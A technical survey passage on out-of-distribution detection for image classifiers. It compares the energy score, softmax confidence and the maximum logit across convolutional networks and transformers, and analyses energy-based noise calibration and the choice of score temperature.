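In newer tests of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, the size of energy's advantage varies. *DAVIS* (2026) compares detectors on networks with four activation functions, which are the functions (such as ReLU) that a network applies between its layers. Energy's AUROC was 2.7 to 3.3 points higher than the MSP's with all four. With ReLU, FPR95 was 58.43% for the MSP and 35.61% for energy, a gap similar to the one found in 2020.

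Liang and colleagues found almost the same AUROC for energy (90.00%) and the MSP (89.83%) on a ResNet-50. Their tests included near-OOD images, whose classes are new but resemble the known ones, and more distant far-OOD images. The MSP was slightly ahead on the two near sets (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), at 88.0% against 87.6%, while energy led on the four far sets, at 91.2% against 90.7%.

Liang and colleagues report a much lower average FPR95 for the MSP (37.17%) than for energy (48.25%). The apparent contradiction with the 2020 result may come from a difference in definition. They define FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar images that pass, but they follow the OpenOOD protocol, whose evaluator computes the share of familiar images that are rejected. If their figures come from that evaluator, the most familiar-looking outliers are a bigger problem for energy than for the MSP, which fits the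 2020 results on textures.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The differences are larger on ImageNet. Gursoy and Mansard tested two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T) on the same images. They also included the maximum logit, which uses $z_{\max}$ as the score. The table gives the average AUROC over their two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets, with the best score in bold.

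| Network | OOD images | Energy | Maximum logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | near | 75.9 | **76.5** | 76.0 |
| ResNet-50 | far | 89.5 | **89.6** | 85.2 |
| RegNet | near | **88.5** | 88.2 | 82.6 |
| RegNet | far | **95.7** | 95.5 | 91.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | near | 62.4 | 68.3 | **73.5** |
| ViT-B/16 | far | 79.0 | 83.5 | **86.0** |
| Swin-T | near | 73.2 | 75.7 | **76.8** |
| Swin-T | far | 81.3 | 84.8 | **86.3** |

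On the convolutional networks, energy is about 4 to 6 points ahead of the MSP, except on near-OOD images with ResNet-50, where they are level. On the transformers, energy trails the MSP in every comparison, by as much as 11 points with ViT-B/16 on near-OOD images. On SSB-Hard, the harder of the two near-OOD sets, energy's AUROC with ViT-B/16 is 58.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

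*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* tests six other ImageNet networks, averaging over six sets of unfamiliar images:

| Network | AUROC: energy | AUROC: maximum logit | AUROC: MSP | FPR95: energy | FPR95: maximum logit | FPR95: MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d (convolutional) | 73.9 | 74.8 | **75.7** | 86.1 | 80.3 | **77.8** |
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | **83.6** | 83.2 | 77.6 | **64.3** | 66.4 | 75.0 |
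| EfficientNetV2 (convolutional) | 76.0 | 79.1 | **81.9** | 63.7 | **55.9** | 56.8 |
| ViT (transformer) | 81.4 | 83.2 | **85.9** | 40.9 | **39.9** | 45.2 |
| Swin (transformer) | 82.2 | 83.6 | **83.7** | 48.7 | **47.9** | 54.2 |
| Eva (transformer) | 86.9 | 87.6 | **88.0** | **34.8** | 36.6 | 40.9 |

On all three transformers, the MSP has the higher AUROC but energy has the lower FPR95, the same pattern as score B. Gursoy and Mansard's reversed measure also fits this pattern. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images with ViT-B/16, a detector would have to flag 89% of familiar images using energy and 67% using the MSP. So a user who sets the threshold to keep 95% of familiar inputs could reasonably prefer energy even on some transformers, but a user who must catch nearly every unfamiliar input should not.

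The table also shows that energy does worse than softmax confidence on some convolutional networks, including EfficientNetV2 and ResNet-50d, which is only a modified ResNet-50. Training may matter as much as architecture. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes a study by Krumpl and colleagues that compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways. None of the 21 detectors tested was best for all 56 models.

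Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and on a ViT. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet as familiar data, and classed the unfamiliar datasets as near, middle or far. For each setting, they identified a group of leading scores whose results did not differ significantly. On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit appeared in this group most often for near datasets, and energy was still in it for middle datasets. For far datasets, scores that measure the geometry of the features did best. They name neither energy nor the MSP among the leading scores on the ViT.

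They list the same six test sets that Liu and colleagues used, and their "near" group contains whichever of these lie closest to the training data. OpenOOD reserves "near" for harder cases, such as CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 network. This difference may explain why their result for near shifts seems to conflict with the ImageNet table, where energy has no advantage over the MSP on ResNet-50. They also trained VGG-13 from scratch but started the ViT from pretrained weights, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

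### Why the winner changes

Energy, the maximum logit and the MSP differ only in how they treat the logits below the largest. Raising these makes an input look more familiar to a detector that uses energy and less familiar to one that uses the MSP, and it has no effect on the maximum logit. Which treatment works best depends on whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs have the higher runners-up, as two invented networks show:

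| Network | Image | Logits | Negative energy | Maximum logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | familiar | 6, 0, 0 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.995 |
| P | unfamiliar | 5.5, 5, 5 | 6.29 | 5.5 | 0.452 |
| Q | familiar | 6, 3, 3 | 6.09 | 6 | 0.909 |
| Q | unfamiliar | 4, 0, 0 | 4.04 | 4 | 0.965 |

In network P, the unfamiliar image activates several classes at once, so energy wrongly ranks it as more familiar than the other image. In network Q, the unfamiliar image activates every class weakly, but its largest logit is still far above the others. The MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, so it ranks this pair wrongly. The maximum logit ranks both pairs correctly.

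Real networks resemble both, because which group has the higher logits at a given rank depends on the architecture, as the previous section noted. The lower logits have more influence with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with CIFAR-10's ten, because many moderate exponentials can add up to a large sum.

The transformer results suggest that ViT-B/16 and Swin-T behave more like network P. The maximum logit beats energy on both, so including the other logits in the sum makes detection worse. The MSP, which treats high values of those logits as a sign that the input is unfamiliar, does better still. The maximum logit never has the lowest average AUROC of the three scores in either ImageNet comparison, so it is the safer choice when nobody can test the scores on the network, although it is seldom much better than the best alternative.

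Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer a more general account based on neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class tend to cluster around their average, and this average tends to line up with the last layer's weights for that class. A large logit then indicates that an input's features point in nearly the same direction as the typical features of some class. If the averages and weights do not line up, a large logit is weaker evidence that the input resembles the class. Their measure of this mismatch was 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the fine-tuned ViTs. Trained models with more similar collapse measurements also had more similar rankings of detectors (correlations of 0.37 to 0.70), though they warn that this association may not be causal.

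### Using the other logits more selectively

If the best way to use the logits below the largest differs between networks, a detector could learn it for each one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* does this with artificial outliers, made by blending pairs of training images and by generating unusual features. It sorts each input's logits by size and keeps the 10% of ranks that best separate training images from these outliers. It then adds or subtracts the logit at each of those ranks, depending on which group has higher values there. Its score had a higher AUROC than energy, the maximum logit and the MSP on all six networks, averaging 86.9%, against 80.7% for energy, 81.9% for the maximum logit and 82.1% for the MSP.

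LogitGap, proposed by Liang and colleagues, measures familiarity by the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others, so higher runner-up logits always lower the score. They found that the lowest logits mostly add noise, so the practical version averages only the highest of the others, for example the top fifth. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 90.62%, about half a point above energy. The gain was larger on CLIP, the image-text model. With ImageNet as the familiar data, energy reached 74.8%, the maximum logit 77.0%, the softmax score 77.2% and LogitGap 79.2%. Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap cannot do worse than the softmax score, but only if the softmax temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. The theorem therefore does not cover the usual softmax at $T = 1$.

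A third approach, GEN, computes a form of entropy from the softmax probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. It beat energy on all four of Gursoy and Mansard's networks, narrowly on the convolutional ones (83.3% against 82.7%, and 92.8% against 92.1%) and by wide margins on ViT-B/16 (83.8% against 70.7%) and Swin-T (85.0% against 77.3%). GEN does this without the common offset that softmax discards, which suggests that the MSP's weakness on convolutional networks comes mainly from using only the largest probability, rather than from the softmax itself.

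Other researchers have kept the energy score and changed the features or logits that go into it. SCALE, which rescales them according to how strongly an image activates the network, raised the AUROC from 82.7% to 88.9% on ResNet-50 but lowered it from 70.7% to 67.0% on ViT-B/16. *Catalyst* (2026) notes that tests of competitive detectors have relied extensively on convolutional networks. Rankings from such tests are therefore a poor guide for someone using a transformer.

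Gursoy and Mansard's own detector, TriScore, combines energy with two other signals. One estimates the smallest change to the features that would erase the top class's lead over the next-highest classes. The other measures how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. TriScore puts the three on a common scale and gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the image. Its energy term uses the correction for class-by-class differences in logits that the previous section described. On its own, that correction lowered near-OOD AUROC from 75.9% to 72.7% on ResNet-50 and raised it only from 73.2% to 73.7% on Swin-T.

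TriScore is designed mainly to detect adversarial images, which here are slightly altered ImageNet photographs. Across ten kinds of attack, energy had an average AUROC between 55% and 70% depending on the network, and the MSP between 58% and 61%. TriScore reached 62% to 72% and was the best of the 16 detectors on all four networks. On ordinary OOD images, seven of the other 15 detectors had a higher average than TriScore. TriScore also needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes per image, and an attacker who knows how it works can evade it.

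### Mistakes on known classes

People often also expect a detector to catch the network's own errors, such as a cat labelled as a dog. In FD-Shifts, a 2023 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues that tests both tasks together, simple scores such as the MSP often remained competitive. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier followed the same protocol for their 22 scores and tested errors on familiar images separately. For these errors, the MSP and GEN were among the leading scores on both VGG-13 and the ViT, although energy led for near-OOD images on VGG-13. They also cite a study of medical images by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, in which no score beat the MSP across all sources of failure.

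If the softmax gave the true class probabilities for each input, the MSP would be the probability that the prediction is right, and no other score computed from the same logits could rank errors better. Energy can rank predictions in the wrong order. An image with logits of 6, 5.8 and 0 could easily belong to either of two classes, and its MSP is 0.55. An image with logits of 5, 0 and 0 is much less ambiguous, and its MSP is 0.99. Yet the first image has the lower energy, −6.60 against −5.01, because both of its leading logits are high.

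Most OOD benchmarks count it as a false alarm when a detector flags an ambiguous image of a familiar class, such as a cat. This puts the MSP at a disadvantage because it gives low values to such images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid the problem by comparing unfamiliar images only with familiar ones that the network classifies correctly. This should, if anything, favour the MSP, so energy's lead on VGG-13 is more convincing than it would be under the usual rule. A system that has to catch both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs may need both scores.

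### Graphs and segmentation

Outside image classification, researchers usually combine energy with other information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes some methods that pass each item's energy along its links, and others that fit a separate energy model to familiar data or train on generated outliers. Sharing scores between neighbours can strengthen a weak signal, but it can also hide an unfamiliar item among familiar ones. *Energy-Aware NECO* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) tests energy in segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel, on a small set of driving scenes. Energy alone had an AUROC of 81.7%, a score based on the geometry of the features had 82.8%, and a weighted average of the two had 85.4%. An ensemble had only 81.2%, but it did better than the combined score when the detector had to catch nearly all unfamiliar pixels.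 The experiment supports adding energy to a geometric score, but it does not show that energy beats softmax confidence on this task, because it did not include the MSP.

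## How can energy be turned into class probabilities?

Flagging an image with a detector doesn't change its class probabilities. The house number with an MSP of 0.99 would still count as 99% certain in any later calculation that uses those probabilities. Willette and colleagues proposed a classifier that uses energy to adjust the probabilities. It adds random noise to the logits, with more noise for higher-energy inputs, and averages the resulting probabilities.

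### Logits as distances

The classifier is meant for few-shot learning, in which a network must classify inputs from new classes given only a few labelled examples of each. The network turns each example into a feature vector, and the average of a class's vectors is its centre. In the basic version, the logit of a class for a new input is minus the squared distance between the input's feature vector and that centre. The softmax then converts the logits into class probabilities as usual.

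Suppose a photograph lies at a distance of 1 from the cat centre and 3 from the dog centre. Its logits are −1 and −9, so the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.9997. The exponentials of the logits add up to 0.368, so the energy is 1.00. A second photograph is far from both centres, with squared distances of 101 and 109. The gap between its logits is still 8, so the softmax again gives 0.9997, but its energy is 101.00.

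The two sets of logits differ only by a common offset of 100. That offset has a fixed meaning here, unlike in an ordinary classifier, because each logit is a negative squared distance. Every logit is therefore at most zero, and a large drop in all of them means that the input is far from every known class. The energy is roughly the squared distance to the nearest centre.

### Learning the shape of each class

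Plain distance treats all directions in feature space alike. If cats vary a lot in one feature and hardly at all in another, a deviation of 2 may be unremarkable in the first and very unusual in the second. A covariance matrix records this spread, and one can use it to rescale the distance:

$$z_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(f - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (f - \mu_k)$$

Here $f$ is the feature vector of the input, $\mu_k$ is the centre of class $k$ and $\Sigma_k$ is its covariance. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the rescaled squared distance (before the factor of one half) along a direction with variance 4, but 16 along a direction with variance 0.25.

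A handful of examples is too few to estimate such a covariance matrix directly. With 64 features, the matrix has 2,080 separate entries, while five examples vary around their average in at most four directions. Willette and colleagues therefore train a second network, an attentive set encoder, to produce the covariance. It takes a class's feature vectors as an unordered set and outputs either one variance per feature or those variances plus a few extra directions in which features vary together. The encoder learns from many small classification tasks, an approach called meta-learning, so it can apply what it learned about the typical spread of a class to classes it has never seen.

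None of this helps if the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same place as a familiar one. Willette and colleagues try to prevent this with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The limit is most useful in networks built from residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input. If two inputs are 10 apart and the correction can change that distance by at most half, they are still between 5 and 15 apart after the block, so a block limited in this way cannot map two different inputs to the same place.

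The guarantee weakens with depth. After ten such blocks, it only ensures that the inputs are at least 0.01 apart. It is also about the distance between inputs, which may not match how much they differ in meaning. The dog from Li and colleagues' experiment, whose features overlap with those of cats, could still land near the cat centre and have low energy.

### Adding noise that grows with energy

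For each input, the method computes the energy of the logits and converts it into a variance:

$$v = h(E) = \max\left(\varepsilon, \frac{E}{\tau}\right)$$

The variance divisor $\tau$ sets how much noise a given energy produces, and the next section covers how to choose it. The small floor $\varepsilon$ keeps the variance positive. The method then replaces each logit with a Gaussian whose mean is the original logit and whose variance is $v$. It draws a value for every class, applies the softmax, and averages the resulting probabilities over many draws. This requires only one forward pass, so it adds little computation.

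The second photograph has logits of −101 for "cat" and −109 for "dog". With a divisor of 1, the variance is 101, so the noise on each logit has a standard deviation of about 10. One draw might add 5 to the cat logit and subtract 3 from the dog logit, giving −96 and −112, which makes "cat" nearly certain. Another might give −110 and −103, which makes "dog" nearly certain. About 71% of draws favour "cat", and the averaged probability is also about 0.71. For the first photograph, the standard deviation is only 1, so the noise almost never reverses the lead of 8.

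The noise lowers confidence even though it is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. Widening a gap from 8 to 18 barely raises the probability, which is already 0.9997, while narrowing it to −2 lowers the probability to 0.12.

The noise also has to be independent across classes. If a draw added the same number to both logits, the softmax would cancel it by offset invariance, and the average would equal the original probability however large the variance. In general, if the noise on two logits has correlation $\rho$, the gap between them has variance

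$$s^2 = 2v(1 - \rho)$$

This is $2v$ for independent noise and zero for shared noise.

### A formula that replaces sampling for two classes

With two classes, the softmax depends only on the gap $g$ between the logits, and it reduces to the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

If $g$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the probability $\sigma(g)$ has a logit-normal distribution, whose average has no exact formula. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) states that the same is true of the softmax in general, and derives a standard approximation for the two-class case. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the derivation in more detail.

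The trick is to replace the sigmoid with a similar curve that is easy to average. The cumulative Gaussian, $\Phi(a)$, is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $a$. It has the same S shape as the sigmoid. At zero, the sigmoid has a slope of $1/4$ and $\Phi(\lambda a)$ has a slope of $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Setting these equal gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{4} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}} \approx 0.627$$

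Now $\Phi(\lambda g)$ is the probability that another Gaussian variable $X$, with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda^2$, falls below $g$. Averaging over $g$ therefore gives the probability that $X - g$ is negative when both vary. The difference of two independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. This one has mean $-m$ and variance $1/\lambda^2 + s^2$, so the average is exactly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1/\lambda^2 + s^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2 s^2}}\right)$$

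Replacing $\Phi(\lambda a)$ with $\sigma(a)$ again gives

$$\text{average probability} \approx \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

The last replacement isn't necessary, since computers can evaluate $\Phi$ easily. But *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* reports that the replacement improves results in practice, perhaps because the sigmoid has thicker tails than the cumulative Gaussian.

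*Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) arrives at the same form with a different constant, $3/\pi^2$ (0.304) instead of $\pi/8$ (0.393), because it matches the variances of the two curves, treated as probability distributions, instead of their slopes at zero. It also lists properties a sensible approximation should have, such as staying between 0 and 1. A second-order expansion around the mean can leave that range, giving a "probability" of about −7 for a gap of 2 with variance 202.

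For the two photographs, with independent noise and a divisor of 1, the gap is 8 and its variance is twice the energy. The last column is an accurate calculation of the average that sampling would approach:

| Logits | Energy | Softmax | Formula with π/8 | Formula with 3/π² | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −9 | 1.00 | 0.9997 | 0.9975 | 0.9982 | 0.9991 |
| −101, −109 | 101.00 | 0.9997 | 0.709 | 0.734 | 0.712 |

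Both formulas show the main effect: the model loses most of its confidence on the distant photograph and keeps nearly all of it on the nearby one. The usual constant is more accurate when there is a lot of noise. For the nearby photograph, it makes the probability of "dog" nearly three times too high (0.0025 instead of 0.0009). This error hardly affects ECE, but it could matter where rare mistakes have serious consequences.

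### A temperature for each input

The formula divides the logit gap by a number that depends on the input, just as temperature scaling divides it by a number that is the same for all inputs. With $s^2 = 2E/\tau$, and the energy high enough for the floor not to apply, this number is

$$T(x) = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi E(x)}{4\tau}}$$

It is 1.34 for the nearby photograph and 8.96 for the distant one. No single temperature could produce both results, because the two photographs have identical softmax probabilities, and any calibrator that uses only those probabilities has to treat both photographs the same way.

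Because $T(x)$ is never below 1, energy-derived variance can reduce confidence but never increase it, so it cannot correct an underconfident network. If all logits receive independent noise with the same variance, the class with the highest original logit also has the highest average probability. The predicted class and accuracy therefore stay the same, apart from random error when the number of draws is small.

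With many classes, averaging over noise in the logits is only loosely comparable to raising the temperature. Suppose the top logit is 10 above 999 equal rivals and the variance on each logit is 2. The softmax gives the top class 0.96, and averaging over the noise lowers this to about 0.83. The two-class formula would suggest a temperature of 1.60, but dividing all the logits by 1.60 would lower the confidence to 0.34, an error that sampling the logits avoids. The results differ because independent noise on the rivals partly averages out, while a higher temperature brings all 999 closer to the top class at once.

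### Applying the method to an ordinary classifier

The energies of the two photographs are positive because their logits are negative distances. An ordinary classifier usually has some positive logits, and its energy is then negative. This causes a problem, shown here by an original calculation with published energies. In Liu and colleagues' example, the CIFAR-10 photograph had an energy of −11.19 and the house number had −7.11. For any positive divisor, $E/\tau$ is negative for both, so $h(E)$ returns the floor. Both images get the same tiny variance and keep almost exactly their softmax probabilities.

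The simplest fix is to add a constant to the energy before dividing. Adding 12 makes the two energies 0.81 and 4.89, which are also the variances if the divisor is 1. If the house number had only one other plausible class, its confidence would fall from 0.99 to about 0.89.

Each network needs its own fitted constant because the common offset of the logits can differ between networks. One reasonable choice is a constant that leaves most familiar held-out images at or near the floor.

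However, changing the constant or divisor cannot fix a poor ranking. If an unfamiliar image has lower energy than a familiar one, it can never receive more noise. With ViT-B/16 on SSB-Hard, where energy's AUROC was 58.8%, the method would reduce confidence on familiar images nearly as often as on unfamiliar ones. Distance logits avoid the problem of negative energy but do not prevent poor rankings.

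### What happens far from the data

Willette and colleagues justify their method by arguing that the softmax of a distance-based classifier stays equally confident once an input has moved beyond the class centres. The added noise should lower confidence as the input moves further away. Whether it does depends on details of the formula, as the following original calculations show.

Place two centres a distance $d$ apart, and move an input along the line through them, past the nearer one. Let its distance from the farther centre be $cd$, with $c > 1$, so that its distance from the nearer one is $(c-1)d$. With plain distances as logits, the gap is

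$$cd - (c-1)d = d$$

which doesn't depend on $c$. The claim of constant confidence is correct in this case. But the classifier uses squared distances, and their gap is

$$c^2d^2 - (c-1)^2d^2 = (2c-1)\,d^2$$

This grows without limit as the input moves away, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. Dey and colleagues describe the same problem for ReLU networks.

The claim does hold for squared distances if the input moves at a right angle to the line. Moving it 10 units in such a direction adds 100 to both squared distances and leaves the gap unchanged, so a photograph with logits of −1 and −9 could become one with −101 and −109. Ten class centres span at most nine dimensions, so in a space of several hundred features, most dimensions are at right angles to every line between centres. Real inputs may not move in those directions, though, because training tunes a network to the directions that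 separate its classes.

Sideways movement therefore brings confidence down to chance, as intended. Along the line, both the gap and the noise grow. For large $c$, the gap is close to $2cd^2$ and the energy to $c^2d^2$. With a divisor of 1, the variance of the gap is then about $2c^2d^2$, and the formula gives

$$\sigma\left(\frac{2cd^2}{\sqrt{\pi c^2 d^2/4}}\right) = \sigma\left(\frac{4d}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

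The distance $c$ cancels, so confidence levels off at 0.905 for $d = 1$ and at 0.989 for $d = 2$. The true averages are slightly higher, at 0.921 and 0.998. A smaller divisor lowers this ceiling but adds noise to familiar inputs.

The result changes if $h(E)$ is the standard deviation of the noise instead of its variance. The variance of the gap then grows with the fourth power of distance, and confidence falls to one half. The table shows both versions, using the two-class formula with $d = 1$ and a divisor of 1:

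| Distance beyond the nearer centre | Softmax | $h(E)$ as variance | $h(E)$ as standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

It is unclear whether Willette and colleagues used $h(E)$ as the variance or the standard deviation. They call it a variance, but their formula for the noisy logits writes it as $\tilde{\sigma}$ without a square, the usual symbol for a standard deviation. The final version of their paper, from March 2022, has the same ambiguity and doesn't link to code that could settle it. The two readings agree when the energy and the divisor are both 1, but they differ considerably for distant inputs. For the photograph with logits of −101 and −109, confidence would be 0.71 with $h(E)$ as the variance and 0.52 with it as the standard deviation.

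A smaller inconsistency is that Willette and colleagues include the factor of one half in the logits but not in the energy. This mismatch halves the gap without reducing the noise, so for $d = 1$ the ceiling under the variance reading falls from 0.905 to 0.76.

Bayesian neural networks, which replace fixed weights with probability distributions over weights, have a similar ceiling on confidence. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that far from the data, the confidence of a two-class ReLU network with Gaussian weights approaches a limit below 1 that depends on the covariance of the weights. This holds even if only the last layer is Bayesian. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, explain why some overconfidence remains. The variance of such a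 network's output grows with the square of the distance from the data, so its standard deviation grows in proportion to distance, as its logits do. The ratio of logits to standard deviation therefore levels off, as it does for squared distances when $h(E)$ is the variance. They add a source of uncertainty whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, which brings confidence down to chance far from the data and leaves predictions near the data unaffected.

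Confidence falls to chance only if the variance of the gap grows faster than the square of the gap. The learned covariances make this condition harder to meet. The calculation so far assumed that both classes have the same spread. Suppose instead that they have nearly the same centre but that, in some direction, one class has a variance of 1 and the other has a variance of 0.5. At a distance of 10 in that direction, the logits are −100 and −200, leaving out the constant factor of one half. The gap now grows with the square of the distance. If $h(E)$ is the variance, the averaged confidence is above 0.9999 at this distance and approaches 1 as the distance grows. If $h(E)$ is the standard deviation, the averaged confidence levels off at about 0.76.

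Under the variance reading, the full method can become nearly certain about inputs that are very far from every class, because one class is more spread out than the others. The standard-deviation reading keeps confidence below 1, but the upper limit rises as the spreads become more unequal. Real images only reach limited distances in feature space, so how much this matters depends on how far unfamiliar inputs lie from the centres and how much the learned covariances differ.

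## Can the scale of the energy be tuned to a dataset shift?

Two numbers set the scale of the energy, and papers write both as $T$. The score temperature is inside the log-sum-exp and affects which inputs have high energy. The variance divisor is the number by which Willette and colleagues divide the energy before using it as noise. It does not change the order of the energies, but it sets how quickly the probabilities soften as energy rises. Either number could in principle be tuned to an expected shift, but only with data that contain information about that shift.

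### What the score temperature does

With the score temperature written out, the energy is

$$E_T(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the largest exponential dominates the sum and $-E_T$ becomes the maximum logit. For large $T$, a series expansion gives

$$-E_T(x) \approx T \log K + \bar{z} + \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{2T}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit and $\text{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logits. The first term is the same for every input and the last one shrinks as $T$ grows, so a very high temperature ranks inputs by their average logit. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) behaves differently at high temperature:

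$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

It ranks inputs by the gap between the largest logit and the average.

Take a familiar image with logits of 8, −4 and −4 and an unfamiliar one with logits of 4.3, −2 and −2. Their average logits are 0 and 0.1. The table subtracts the shared term $T \log 3$ from the negative energies:

| Temperature | Negative energy, familiar | Negative energy, unfamiliar | MSP, familiar | MSP, unfamiliar |
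|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.90 | 3.21 | 0.99999 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.57 | 0.624 | 0.484 |
| 100 | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.361 | 0.347 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.104 | 0.3360 | 0.3347 |

At a temperature of 1,000, a difference of 0.1 in the average logit is enough to reverse the energy ranking, while the MSP still ranks the pair correctly.

This explains why a high temperature helped one score and hurt the other. Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and Rayadurgam Srikant published a detector called ODIN in 2018. According to *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), it alters the image slightly in the direction of the gradient of the softmax score, then computes the MSP at a high temperature, 1,000. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ODIN had an average FPR95 of 35.71%, against 51.04% for the ordinary MSP and 33.01% for energy. Altering the image may account for part of ODIN's gain over the ordinary MSP.

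Liu and colleagues then tried raising the temperature of the energy score. On their CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 rose as they increased it from 1 to 1,000, so they recommended leaving it at 1. They attribute this to high temperatures making the predictions more uniform and the energies harder to tell apart, but high temperatures make ODIN's probabilities more uniform too. The more important difference is that at high temperatures ODIN's ranking still depends on the largest logit, whereas energy's depends almost entirely on the average logit, which often differs little between familiar and unfamiliar images.

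ODIN's high-temperature ranking is also close to that of LogitGap, the detector described earlier, which compares the largest logit with the others. If LogitGap averages all the other logits, its gap is exactly $K/(K-1)$ times $z_{\max} - \bar{z}$, so the two rankings agree in the high-temperature limit. Inputs can still be ranked at high temperatures, although the probability values lose information by being spread too thinly, as Liang and colleagues argue.

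A high temperature does not help the MSP on every network, either. In Gursoy and Mansard's ImageNet tests, ODIN had a higher AUROC than the MSP on the two convolutional networks (82.1% against 80.6% on ResNet-50, and 89.4% against 87.1% on RegNet). On the transformers, its AUROC was much lower than the MSP's (70.2% against 79.8% on ViT-B/16, and 70.7% against 81.5% on Swin-T).

Between the two extremes, $-E_T$ rises with $T$ at a rate equal to the entropy of the softmax probabilities at that temperature. Inputs with flat logits therefore gain the most, so raising the temperature tends to hurt detection when unfamiliar inputs have the flatter logits. The maximum logit is the limit of $-E_T$ as $T$ approaches zero. It outperformed energy at $T = 1$ on both transformers, so a temperature near zero would have been better there.

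### When a high score temperature helped

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report the opposite of Liu and colleagues' result. They trained networks on labelled CIFAR-10 images together with unlabelled photographs from Tiny ImageNet, some of which show CIFAR-10 classes. Training assigns labels to the unlabelled images that seem familiar and pushes the rest towards equal class probabilities. They then computed energy at what they call "a large temperature value", and named the result T-energy. The table compares three scores on their network and on one trained with UDG, an earlier method for the same task:

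| Network | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDG | MSP | 36.22 | **93.78** |
| UDG | Energy at $T = 1$ | 34.90 | 90.65 |
| UDG | T-energy | **21.57** | 92.44 |
| Lu and colleagues | MSP | 13.55 | 95.56 |
| Lu and colleagues | Energy at $T = 1$ | 12.86 | 96.05 |
| Lu and colleagues | T-energy | **8.53** | **96.47** |

The higher temperature improved the energy score's performance on both networks by both measures, though on UDG the MSP still had a higher AUROC. The paper's headline improvement of 27.69 points in FPR95 is less informative, because it comes from comparing T-energy on the new network with the MSP on UDG. With T-energy on both networks, the difference is 13.04 points.

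The expansion above suggests why these networks might differ from Liu and colleagues'. If the average logit hardly varied, the energy at a high temperature would rank inputs by the variance of their logits instead. Pushing outliers towards equal probabilities makes their logits nearly equal, so their variance is small. The penalty does not directly change the average, because its gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero, as do those of the ordinary loss. A high temperature may therefore suit networks trained this way, but this is a conjecture, and one result is evidence against it. Lu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.96% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, apparently with T-energy, against 50.03% for ordinary energy in their main comparison. The accuracies differ slightly, so these may not be the same network.

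Their CIFAR-100 results deserve less weight. With Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data, they report an FPR95 of 1.95% and an AUROC of 90.28%, which cannot both be right. An FPR95 of 1.95% means that 95% of familiar images outrank 98.05% of unfamiliar ones, so the AUROC must be at least 93.1%. Without Tiny ImageNet, their average FPR95 rises from 41.05% to 48.87%.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reran Lu and colleagues' code with the MSP as the score and got an FPR95 of 22.79% on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.55% in the original paper. Gaps in results between papers therefore reflect differences between training runs as well as the choice of score, so comparisons within one network are better evidence for T-energy.

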